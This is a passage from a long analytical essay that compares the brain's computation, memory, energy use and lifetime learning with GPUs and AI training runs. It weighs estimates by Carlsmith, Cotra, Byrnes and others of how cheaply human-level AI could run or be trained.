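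At 32 bits, 1e15 FLOP/s takes 12 RTX 4090 cards, so one card would be enough only if the estimate were about ten times lower. Some of Carlsmith's inputs look too high. His count of 1e15 synapses seems to come partly from treating every neuron like the large cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. Many neurons have far fewer, and 1e14 is probably closer. The average firing rate is also probably closer to 0.1 than 1 spike per second, because the neurons that fire fastest tend to be small. With these changes, between 1e13 and 1e14 spikes arrive at synapses each second. At one operation per arriving spike, a single RTX 4090 is roughly fast enough.

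Whether one operation is enough depends on how much of a neuron's complexity matters. Neurons may be like transistors. Predicting everything measurable about a transistor takes a model with dozens of adjustable parameters, but you can predict what a chip will compute by treating each transistor as a switch. In one simplified picture of a neuron, a cluster of neighboring synapses sets off a local pulse only if all of them are active together, and a pulse from any cluster is enough to make the neuron fire. This amounts to ANDs joined by ORs, which take a computer much less work than one multiplication per synapse.

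Carlsmith makes a similar point with the V100, a chip with about 2e10 transistors that runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

Both comparisons show that a count of the brain's parts could be a huge overestimate, but they are weaker evidence that it is one. Engineers design transistors so that only whether they are on or off matters, while evolution did not have to keep neurons simple, and the brain may use their messy details.

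People who favor the low figure often reduce it further. A programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly as code for computer chips instead of simulating neurons, which might reduce the computing power needed by another factor of 100. That factor is a guess, but the estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s doesn't depend on it.

In January 2023, one advocate of this view gave 75 percent odds that a gaming computer with a single RTX 4090 could run an AI as inventive as von Neumann at human speed. This assumed about three years of work on efficiency after people learn how to build such an AI. The advocate gave 85 percent odds that a high-end gaming computer of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. The advocate's main doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that makes brains efficient and use brute force instead.

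Other people think the brain needs far more computing power, mainly because of learning. One of them estimates that the region around each synapse behaves like a system of about ten interacting quantities that change about 100 times a second. That comes to 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same person would give a much lower figure for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

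### Whether a gaming card can hold and move enough

So far the comparison has covered only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. The brain meets this condition easily because each synapse both stores information and acts on it, but in a graphics card, most of the memory is on chips separate from the processor.

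Critics of the one-card estimate argue that this difference matters more than FLOP/s. A card reaches its advertised speed by multiplying dense grids of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. Even within a small region, a neuron connects to at most about a tenth of the others. A card that treated the network as a dense grid would process about 1e15 entries per update, mostly zeros. At 100 updates a second, this would take 1e17 FLOP/s, or about 100 cards even at their fastest low-precision setting and 600 at 16 bits.

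The card could skip the zeros and handle only the spikes that occur, but it would then have to fetch a synapse's strength from memory for almost every operation. At one byte per strength, 1e14 arrivals per second require 1e14 bytes per second. The RTX 4090's memory delivers about 1e12, so the job again takes about 100 cards. A company serving many users can fetch a number once and use it for all of them, but a single mind running alone can't do this. With the lower count of 1e13 arrivals per second, ten cards would be fast enough.

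If the machine has to store every synapse separately, memory capacity is a bigger obstacle than speed. At one byte each, 1e14 synapses fill 100 terabytes, the memory of about 4,200 RTX 4090s. Another critic, assuming somewhat fewer synapses, calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic but that storing the connections would take hundreds of data-center chips.

Defenders of the one-card estimate reply that a machine needs the brain's knowledge, not a copy of its wiring. The brain may use many synapses to store one fact because it needs that fact in many separate calculations, or because single synapses are unreliable. In the original version of the estimate, an adult's knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes. A card could hold that much and read all of it 100 times a second, and it might not need to read all of it, since most memories are idle at any given moment.

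The critics answer that squeezing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes might increase the arithmetic required. Nearly every number in a compact network takes part in every step, whereas a large, sparse network can leave most of its numbers unused.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, offers a rough test of whether storing knowledge compactly makes a model use more computation than the brain. It has 175 billion parameters, so it takes about 3.5e11 operations to produce a token. Suppose that a tenth of the brain handles language and similar knowledge and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, that tenth performs 3e12 operations per thought, about nine times as many as GPT-3 uses per token. Compact storage therefore doesn't seem to have made GPT-3 wasteful. But if the whole brain runs at closer to 1e13 FLOP/s, the two figures are about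 equal, and nobody knows whether a token is a fair match for a thought.

In June 2024, the advocate who had given the 75 percent odds raised the storage estimate to 100 gigabytes, partly because some people have memorized thousands of books, but kept the odds the same. The change matters more than the unchanged odds suggest, because the one-card claim now depends on an assumption that the 10-gigabyte estimate didn't need. Holding 100 gigabytes would take five RTX 4090s, so a single card would have to leave most of the knowledge in the computer's slower main memory and fetch it when needed. That could work if a thought draws on only a small part of what a person knows.

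The dispute is about whether thinking requires memory for every synapse or only for every piece of knowledge. Learning makes this harder to settle, because a network with spare memory can keep track of many tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, and this may be how people learn so much from few examples. A machine as inventive as von Neumann would have to learn while it worked, so it might need that spare memory even if its settled knowledge fits on one card. Those who favor low estimates reply that such learning involves fewer than one spike in a hundred, so the tentative ideas could be kept in slower storage. Nobody has measured that fraction, and if it is much larger, a gaming card with enough FLOP/s could still have hundreds of times too little memory.

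## What the brain's 20 watts show about energy

Estimates of how many operations a brain performs differ by factors of thousands, but physiologists know its power use, about 20 watts, to within about a fifth. Some people say that if 20 watts is enough for a person, a machine should be able to think with as little power. Others say that the brain already gets nearly as much computing out of 20 watts as physics allows, so a mind that needs far less is unlikely.

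### Where the figure comes from

The measurements go back to the 1940s. Kety and Schmidt (*The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, 1948) had 14 healthy young men breathe dilute nitrous oxide for ten minutes while lying at rest. Blood samples from an artery and a large vein draining the brain showed how fast the gas built up, which gave the blood flow. Multiplying the flow by the difference in oxygen between artery and vein gave the brain's oxygen use, which averaged 3.3 milliliters per minute per 100 grams of brain.

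BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* has a slightly higher value of 3.5, which comes to 49 milliliters a minute for a brain of 1,400 grams. That is almost a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, and burning glucose releases about 21 joules per milliliter of oxygen, so

49 ml per minute × 21 joules per ml ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 17 watts.

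Kety and Schmidt's average gives 16 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* starts from about 400 kilocalories a day, which is 19 watts, and rounds up to 20. Twenty watts is therefore slightly high.

Much less than 20 watts goes to anything like computing. According to *Brain Temperature*, cells capture only about 40 percent of the energy in glucose, or about 8 watts, as ATP, the molecule that powers their work. The rest becomes heat. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) report in *The metabolic costs of cognition* that signaling takes about 70 percent of the energy in gray matter, where the synapses are. Most of the rest keeps cells alive and holds their membranes at the right voltage. In white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, signaling takes only 18 percent.

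*The restless brain* gives signaling's share of the whole brain's energy use as 60 to 80 percent but advises caution about the basis for that estimate. One estimate for spikes and their direct effects in the human cortex is as low as 13 percent. Signaling therefore uses between 1 and 6 watts. Nobody can divide that power between signaling and computing, because a synapse does both when it passes on a signal and adjusts its strength.

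Jamadar and colleagues find that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy when working on a task than when resting. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) explains that this comparison is based on scans of glucose use and blood flow. Five percent of 20 watts is 1 watt, but this doesn't mean that a machine could think on 1 watt, because the brain needs that extra watt on top of the energy it already uses at rest.

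At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours over 30 years. That much electricity costs about $530 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a one-gigawatt data center uses the same amount in 19 seconds.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a certain amount of heat whenever it erases information. To see why, picture a bit as a single gas molecule in a box. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. One can let it roam the whole box and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule pushes back, and the work needed to halve the volume from V to V/2 is

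∫ (kT/v) dv, taken from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 3e-21 joules, all released as heat. This is called the Landauer limit. A better design can't get below it, because erasing a bit removes disorder from the memory, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else.

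Twenty watts can therefore power at most 7e21 bit erasures per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than 7e21 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's upper bound.

Cooling the computer to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would cut the limit to about a quarter, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the saving by pumping the heat back out into a warm room. A reversible computer could go below the limit by never erasing anything, so that every step could run backward. Engineers have not yet made a practical one.

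### Brains and chips against the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses the Landauer limit to estimate a ceiling of 3e19 FLOP per joule. Forethought assumes 10 bit erasures per operation, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more.

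Forethought estimated that chips in March 2025 performed about 1e13 FLOP per joule, which matches the best data-center chips of the time at 4-bit precision. Nvidia's Rubin, presented in January 2026, performs about 3.5e16 4-bit operations a second during training and draws roughly 2 kilowatts, so the figure is now closer to 2e13. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that present chip technology could improve on the March 2025 figure 200-fold.

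| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if it performs 1e13 FLOP/s | 5e11 |
| Brain, if it performs 1e15 FLOP/s | 5e13 |
| Brain, if it performs 1e17 FLOP/s | 5e15 |
| RTX 4090 at 16 bits (450 watts) | 4e11 |
| H100 at 16 bits (700 watts) | 1.4e12 |
| Rubin at 4 bits (about 2 kilowatts) | about 2e13 |
| Limit of present chip technology | about 2e15 |
| Landauer limit at 8 bits | 3e19 |

At Carlsmith's middle figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs about 35 times as many operations per joule as an H100 and 3 times as many as a Rubin chip. If the brain performs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the H100 is more efficient. At the middle figure, the brain uses 2e-14 joules per operation, or 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

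The table makes chips look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the energy they use to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids most of this energy use because its synapses also serve as memory.

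### The case that the brain is near a practical limit

Those who think the brain can't be improved on by much start by rejecting the Landauer limit as a yardstick. Heat constantly jostles any physical bit, and the chance that it flips a bit protected by an energy E is about

error rate ≈ e^(−E/kT).

If E is only kT ln 2, the error rate is one half and the bit is useless. At 5 times that energy the error rate is about 3 percent, and at about 55 times, or 1.6e-19 joules, it is practically zero. On this view, a fast computer needs tens of times the theoretical minimum energy for each reliable bit.

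Moving a bit takes more energy. A wire can be modeled as a chain of pieces about a nanometer long, each of which needs the energy of one reliable bit to pass the signal on. This model predicts roughly 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometer, close to what engineers measure in the wiring of real chips. The brain has about 1e18 nanometers of fibers carrying about 10 bits a second each, which comes to 1 watt. Fibers that tolerate more errors could need only a tenth of that.

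Suppose, finally, that each synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength with 8 bits of precision. It does this by letting ions (charged particles) through, and because their number varies at random, each extra bit of precision requires four times as many. Eight bits require about 65,000 ions, close to estimates of how many actually cross the membrane when a synapse fires. Each multiplication then uses at least 1e-15 joules, so 1e14 to 1e15 of them a second use at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

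Together the wires and synapses need between 0.2 and 2 watts, and the brain uses 1 to 6 watts for signaling. The brain would therefore be within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that an ordinary, irreversible machine of its kind could achieve.

By the same reasoning, today's chips look inefficient at running a brain-sized network. Suppose the network's connection strengths take up 1e15 bits and sit in memory 3 centimeters from the processor. Reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A thousand copies of the network could share each reading, reducing the power to 300 watts per copy, but a single copy running alone would need the full 300 kilowatts.

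### Why critics think it is not close

Critics find it implausible that a synapse operates anywhere near the physical limit for single bits, because it lets in tens of thousands of ions to deliver one number and then uses energy to pump them all out again. Erasing the ten or so bits in a digital multiplication requires at least 3e-20 joules, about 30,000 times less than the 1e-15 joules in the argument above. Defenders reply that a real 8-bit multiplier needs around 10,000 transistors joined by 100,000 short pieces of wire, and that these use at least as much energy as the synapse.

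That is a good reply about circuits engineers know how to build, but the defenders' numbers are less certain than they look. They assume 8 bits of precision, while some measurements of synapses suggest an average of about 5. A 5-bit multiplication takes 1/64 as many particles as an 8-bit one, so the minimum energy could be much lower and the brain much further from it. The defenders point out that a few precise synapses would account for most of the total. That limits the saving, but we still don't know how large the saving is.

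The rule for wires isn't a law of physics either. Ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 meters, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2e-21 to 5e-21 joules per bit per nanometer, or 20 to 50 times less than the rule predicts for a reliable wire. Such cable is far too thick for a skull, but a machine doesn't have to fit in one. Light and superconducting wires could also carry signals with much less loss, though the parts are currently bulky or need extreme cold.

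The critics seem to be right that the brain is far from thermodynamic limits, but the defenders may still be right about hardware over the next decade or two. They estimate that conventional technology can become 10 to 100 times more energy-efficient than current chips, which isn't far from the 200-fold potential gain that Forethought reports. The two sides disagree mostly about reversible, optical and other exotic computers, which aren't needed to match a brain.

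### Energy per operation and operations per thought

The energy needed to think something through is the number of operations it takes multiplied by the energy per operation. The Landauer limit, the wires and the ions all concern the energy per operation, and they can't show how many operations the thinking requires. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering an argument about one with an argument about the other. Rewriting a program may let a chip do the same job with a thousandth of the operations, without changing the energy the chip uses per operation.

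Even if neurons are superb devices, a person can use them to run a very inefficient algorithm, such as long multiplication. Someone who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses 6,000 joules of energy in their brain. A processor uses less than a billionth of a joule for the multiplication itself, so it is trillions of times more efficient at this task.

Defenders of the brain's efficiency accept the point about arithmetic, which evolution never selected for. For vision and other ancient skills, they argue that evolution tuned the brain's hardware so well that it must have tuned its methods too, and that artificial networks trained on images arrive at similar solutions. This is some evidence that the brain's methods for vision are efficient, but much weaker evidence for science or strategy, which are nearly as new as arithmetic. Calling the brain efficient because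 a copy of it would need as much energy is nearly circular, since it doesn't compare the brain's methods with other ways of doing the same tasks.

### What the electricity would cost

Energy would add little to the cost of running a single AI. Byrnes notes that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far below the pay of a skilled worker in a rich country. Defenders of the brain's efficiency mostly agree that being a hundred or a thousand times less energy-efficient than the brain wouldn't stop anyone from running such a machine, though being a billion times less efficient would.

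Language models that serve many users at once already use about as much power per user as a brain, or less. Llama 3.1 405B takes 8e11 operations per token. An H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, and at 40 percent of its peak speed it would use about 3 joules per token. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second, so the model uses about 10 watts at that pace. Newer chips using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers would cut this to 1 to 3 watts. A model that used 5 trillion parameters for every token would take 10 to 40 watts on the newer chips, though another estimate for that size is 6 to 12 watts.

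These figures assume the chips are kept busy. When a model writes out an answer, the processor is often idle while data loads from memory, so the actual energy use may be several times higher. A model that writes long hidden reasoning before it answers also uses many more tokens. A lone user has no one to share the hardware with, and an eight-chip H100 server can draw around 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains.

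Energy matters more for large numbers of minds. A billion machines at 20 kilowatts each would need 20 terawatts, more than five times the world's average electricity output. At 20 watts each, they would need less than 1 percent of that output.

Power use also matters for a machine at home, where 20 kilowatts would take about a dozen ordinary American household circuits. An RTX 4090 gaming card draws 450 watts, about 22 times as much as the brain. If chips' energy efficiency improved by the full 200-fold, a card drawing the same power could do 9e17 low-precision operations a second. A tenfold improvement would allow about 4.5e16, or 45 times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain. The energy needed for arithmetic is therefore unlikely to prevent a brain-like AI from running on a future gaming card.

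Fetching data might take too much energy for a gaming computer to run a brain-like mind. If a lone mind of this kind had to fetch one byte from separate memory for each of 1e14 signals a second, it would use about 16 kilowatts at 1.3 nanojoules per 8 bytes. The electricity would cost only $1.60 an hour, but no gaming computer could supply that much power or get rid of the heat. The designer would have to put the memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does, or find an algorithm that fetches data less often.

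## What a human lifetime shows about training cost

An adult brain can think with a modest amount of computation partly because it has already spent decades learning. If we treat those decades as a training run, the number of operations the brain performs during them is an upper limit on the computation a system with the right design needs to go from knowing almost nothing to having adult abilities.

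### Growing up, counted in FLOP

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. (TAI is transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast.) At Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, the lifetime learning compute is

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

If the brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, 30 years of human learning takes about 1e23 FLOP, and a gaming card of that speed would also need about 30 years to do it. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts a 30-year human "training run" at 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain's computing speed gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. The top of that range deserves some weight here because the case for it rests mainly on the computation the brain may need for learning.

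AI companies have passed all of these figures. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3e23 FLOP, a third of a lifetime at Cotra's figure. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took as much computation as 500 lifetimes, or five if the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP per second. If the amount of computation were all that mattered, somebody could have trained an AI with an adult's abilities around 2020. Something else must have been missing, such as the design, the data or the memory.

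Moving data to and from memory could take much longer than the arithmetic. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a human lifetime also involves 1e23 to 1e25 bytes of memory traffic, at least ten times more than the training of GPT-4. An H100 chip reads about 3.35e12 bytes a second, so it would need about 9,500 years to read 1e24 bytes, but only about 80 years to perform 1e24 FLOP. Developers mostly avoid this problem by training on many pieces of text at once, so that they can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. A machine that had to learn from one experience at a time, as a child does, couldn't do this.

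### A child's words and a model's words

People speak at about 2.5 words a second, so a child who hears two hours of speech a day hears 6.6 million words a year and about 130 million by the age of 20. Reading a lot might double that. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 40,000 times as many as a person takes in by that age. The gap can be even larger in games. According to Cotra, AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years.

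Comparing word counts slightly exaggerates how much more data language models need than children. Children also learn from sight and touch, although people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without sight, the largest of these other sources of data. Language models also learn dozens of languages and nearly every academic subject, which no one does growing up. Some of their training text goes toward breadth that a dangerous system might not need.

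Researchers have tried to close this gap through the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023 and limits its main category to 100 million words, about as many as a child has met by early adolescence. The best entries have done well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, sometimes better than models trained on thousands of times more text, but they remain far from adult abilities. A small dataset also doesn't necessarily mean a small training run, because entrants can train on the same text many times, and in the 2024 round those who used more compute tended to score higher.

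Models have come much further at learning quickly once trained. Cotra expected that human-like learning would probably arise this way, with a slow, simple training method producing a network that has its own faster way of picking up new skills. Cotra estimated that training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take about 2e25 FLOP, and as of 2020 nobody had built one. By 2026 OpenAI's Astra had effectively reached human parity on the unfamiliar problems of ARC-AGI-3. So a machine can now learn some new things from as little experience as a person, but its training took as much compute as hundreds of human lifetimes.

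### The cost of evolution

A human lifetime may understate the computing power needed for training, because a newborn brain isn't a blank network. Evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and a full estimate might have to include that process.

Cotra estimates how much computation it involved. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 6e8 years ago, which Cotra rounds to 1e16 seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so Cotra assumes about 1e21 creatures alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a small worm, performing about 1e4 FLOP/s. Then

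1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.

(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, gives 1e45, but the original figure is 1e41.) At that rate, Grok 4's whole training run used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

This is a poor guide to what engineers would need. Nearly all of the 1e41 operations took place in worms going about their lives. The number of worms depended on the food supply, not on how many an efficient search would use, and whether a worm left descendants depended heavily on luck. AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution, so by this yardstick it should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Cotra gives about 90 percent odds that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough even with the methods of 2020. Cotra's estimates all concern that year's methods, as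 Ahuja and Schmidt make clear in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, so they aren't estimates of the minimum.

The figure could also be too low, because it counts only the computation inside brains. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment, including weather, predators and prey. That is a serious problem for the claim that 1e41 would be enough to repeat evolution, but building general AI doesn't require repeating it.

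More importantly, evolution corresponds to research rather than training. It found the design once, and each child since then has needed only a lifetime of learning. The compute used to discover a method doesn't count toward the minimum. But if babies inherited something like a finished model, a lifetime of learning would understate the compute needed for training, just as counting only the last few adjustments to a finished model would.

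### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so recording the genome takes two bits per letter, or about 6e9 bits (750 megabytes) in total. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the limit for the brain's learning algorithm at about 1e9 bits. That seems reasonable, since much of the genome has no known function and much of the rest builds other organs.

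An adult brain has around 1e14 synapses. Storing just one bit about each would take over 10,000 times the genome's entire capacity, so DNA can't list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for growing a brain, for how it learns and for what it finds rewarding. For comparison, storing the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits each takes about a thousand times the genome's capacity.

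Byrnes describes the human cortex as roughly 100 million copies of one repeating unit, which start out more or less random and learn. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, which evolution can't have trained for any of those tasks.

Despite its small size, a genome could in principle hold a fair amount of ready-made knowledge. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 1.5 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 750 megabytes, about the size of the human genome. A foal that walks within hours of its birth clearly inherits some knowledge, and Cotra suggests that human babies may be born with expectations about faces, the edges of objects, simple physics and the structure of language. But a mouse's genome is about as large as ours, and people can't inherit knowledge of chemistry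 or computer networks. They probably inherit a good way to learn plus some helpful assumptions. A programmer who knew what these were could write them in using little computing power, and one who didn't might need some extra training to make up for it.

A compact design can still take a lot of computing power to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, yet no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Cotra considers a case in which researchers search for a genome-sized design by training, judging each attempt over simulated years of experience. The median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP, the equivalent of 3 billion lifetimes. Cotra doubted that anyone would manage this soon, because such a design would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, whereas ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100.

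| What the count covers | FLOP | Lifetimes at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e23 to 1e24 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| A human lifetime at 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 | 100 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 500 |
| Finding a genome-sized design by training, with 2020 methods | 3e33 | 3 billion |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 1e17 |

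Researchers can do better than blind search by studying brains, reasoning about learning and testing ideas on small networks. So far these methods haven't revealed the brain's design. Byrnes expects somebody to find it, but he concedes that the dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another and that none has led to a simulation that is useful in practice. Getting from an ordinary mind to one like von Neumann's may take a further search, because his brain did about as much computation as anyone else's while he was growing up, yet almost nobody else developed a mind like his.

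### Training compared with running

Brains and language models also divide their computation differently between learning and working. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. By one extrapolation from language models, training a human-level AI would take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of its work, about ten million times the human ratio.

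Much of that difference comes from the extrapolation. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6e25 FLOP, and running it nonstop for a year at ten tokens a second takes 2.5e20 FLOP. The ratio is about 140,000, not quite four orders of magnitude above the brain's. The larger ratio assumes that future models will need far more training relative to their size. Cotra's estimates assume this too, and they depend on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The median estimate is 1e31 FLOP if that takes seconds or minutes, and 1e38 if it takes about a year. Even the lower figure implies a ratio of about 30 million for a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP/s.

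One suggested explanation for the remaining four orders of magnitude is that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. A widely used rule for language models, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought applies it to a brain with 1e14 synapses that takes in one piece of data a second. By my arithmetic, such a brain should keep learning for some 60 million years. On this view, evolution produced big, undertrained brains because lives are short, and a designer without that constraint could reach the same ability with less computing power than the human figure.

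I doubt that this is most of the story.

The rule describes one kind of network, and the brain may learn differently. Applying the rule to the brain also treats every synapse as a separate parameter, although the brain probably stores much less than that. And people's skills tend to level off after some years of practice, which would be odd if their brains had too little data.

Inherited assumptions probably explain part of the gap, and the learning method probably explains more. Standard neural network training applies the same simple adjustment rule to every example. A person who learns a surprising fact can work out what it implies and revise many beliefs at once. If that is the main difference, a method that learns far more from each example is possible, though nobody has devised one yet.

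### Byrnes's bet on a different method

Byrnes expects such a method. He guesses that one consumer gaming card will be enough both to train a human-level AI from random starting values and to run it, and that the training will take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, so his guess could mean as little as 2.5e21 FLOP. That is below even the low estimate for a human lifetime, and the lifetime argument alone can't support his guess.

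Cotra thought it unlikely that a training run of 1e24 FLOP or somewhat more would be enough, because many companies could have afforded one in 2020 and the rewards for success would have been enormous, so somebody should already have done it. Even assuming that a human lifetime is the right comparison, Cotra's median estimate of the requirement was about 1e27 FLOP, partly because artificial things tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times more resources to produce than their natural counterparts. GPT-6 Astra was trained with close to 1e27 FLOP and much better methods than those of 2020, but the economy is not growing ten times as fast.

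Byrnes replies that people do overlook valuable ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that a simple idea can be very hard to find. In 2025 he illustrated the second point with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that might have a short, elegant proof nobody had found.

The economic argument is good evidence that the methods of 2020 couldn't train a human-level AI with 1e24 FLOP. It is much weaker evidence about methods nobody had thought of yet. But Byrnes also holds that language models will never reach superintelligence, and their progress since 2025 has made that harder to believe. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no new paradigm had replaced them as of 2026. A method that needs far less compute could still exist, because the evidence for it is how little compute children need to learn, not that language models fail.

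If such a method exists, finding it may not take large experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that shares Byrnes's expectation, points out that researchers could test and improve it much faster than they can improve language models, because each complete training run would need so little computing power.

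## How far below the brain the minimum could lie

The brain only sets an upper limit on the computing power that general intelligence needs. Some people think the minimum is close to that limit, and others think it is several hundred million times lower. They disagree mostly about how good the brain's methods are.

### Three views of the brain's methods

The lowest well-known guess comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2021, he and Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, were debating how governments might control AI. Ngo asked how much improved methods could get out of existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with clumsier control of a body. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers could eventually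 do it on a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

A fast 286 processor runs at 12.5 million cycles a second and can do about 2 to 6 million additions a second. Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, is at least 150 million times higher. A typical home computer of 1995 did about 1e8 operations a second, one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's figure.

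Yudkowsky's main reason is that speeding up one algorithm often saves much less computation than switching to a different one. He doesn't think training huge networks by small repeated adjustments is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. For a long time, nobody could train neural networks with more than a few layers, and he credits a new training idea in about 2006 with starting the modern field. He expects more changes of that size if the world lasts long enough. Ngo doubted that there had been such a break, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily over decades.

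Yudkowsky also thinks that anyone who understood how an AI or a brain uses computation would stop using one to estimate the other. Ngo objected that learning more about human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build general AI but wouldn't describe them, because correct ideas would be dangerous to publish and wrong ones would prove nothing. Withholding them may be responsible, but it leaves others with no calculation to check, and the 286 figure remains a hunch.

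The advocate who gave 75 percent odds that one gaming card can run an AI as inventive as von Neumann expects much less from better algorithms. When someone proposes a cleverer way to organize a mind, they usually think the brain already works that way or does something better. A machine could drop the sense of smell and other abilities that science doesn't need, but that might only halve the computing power needed. A larger saving, of unknown size, may be possible because evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to science.

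The bigger reductions in the one-card estimate come from differences in hardware between brains and chips. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, and on this view it exists largely to make up for how slowly nerves carry signals, a problem chips don't have. So even if the brain's algorithm is nearly as good as possible, a computer could run it with far fewer operations than simulating neurons would take.

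*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the minimum closest to the brain's computing power. It argues that intelligence comes from one fairly obvious way of learning, which evolution found several times and AI researchers had largely worked out by the 1990s. A system's intelligence then depends mainly on how much computation goes into its training. On this view, people differ from other primates because their brains are about three times larger and their childhoods about three times longer, which together give roughly ten times as much training. The essay predicted in 2023 that human-level AI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4 and superintelligence far more.

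Even so, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* doesn't claim that today's networks are designed and trained in the best possible way. At roughly 10 tokens a second, a person takes in about 10 billion tokens in 30 years, while GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. A developer can use the same compute to train a brain-sized network for one lifetime or a network a hundred times smaller for much longer. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person but was worse than human experts at handling new problems. The essay's argument that the brain is efficient also relies heavily on energy per operation, which doesn't determine how many operations a thought requires.

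### Could a 286 think?

One objection to the 286 is that it's too slow for vision. Even at one addition per pixel, it could process at most about a tenth of a high-definition video feed.

Lower resolution weakens the objection. A robot catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away might need three grayscale images of 320 by 240 pixels to work out where the ball is going. A simple image filter does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. At 13 cycles per multiplication and 7 per addition, filtering takes 14.4 microseconds per pixel, or 1.1 seconds per image. The robot would finish filtering its third image long after the ball had landed.

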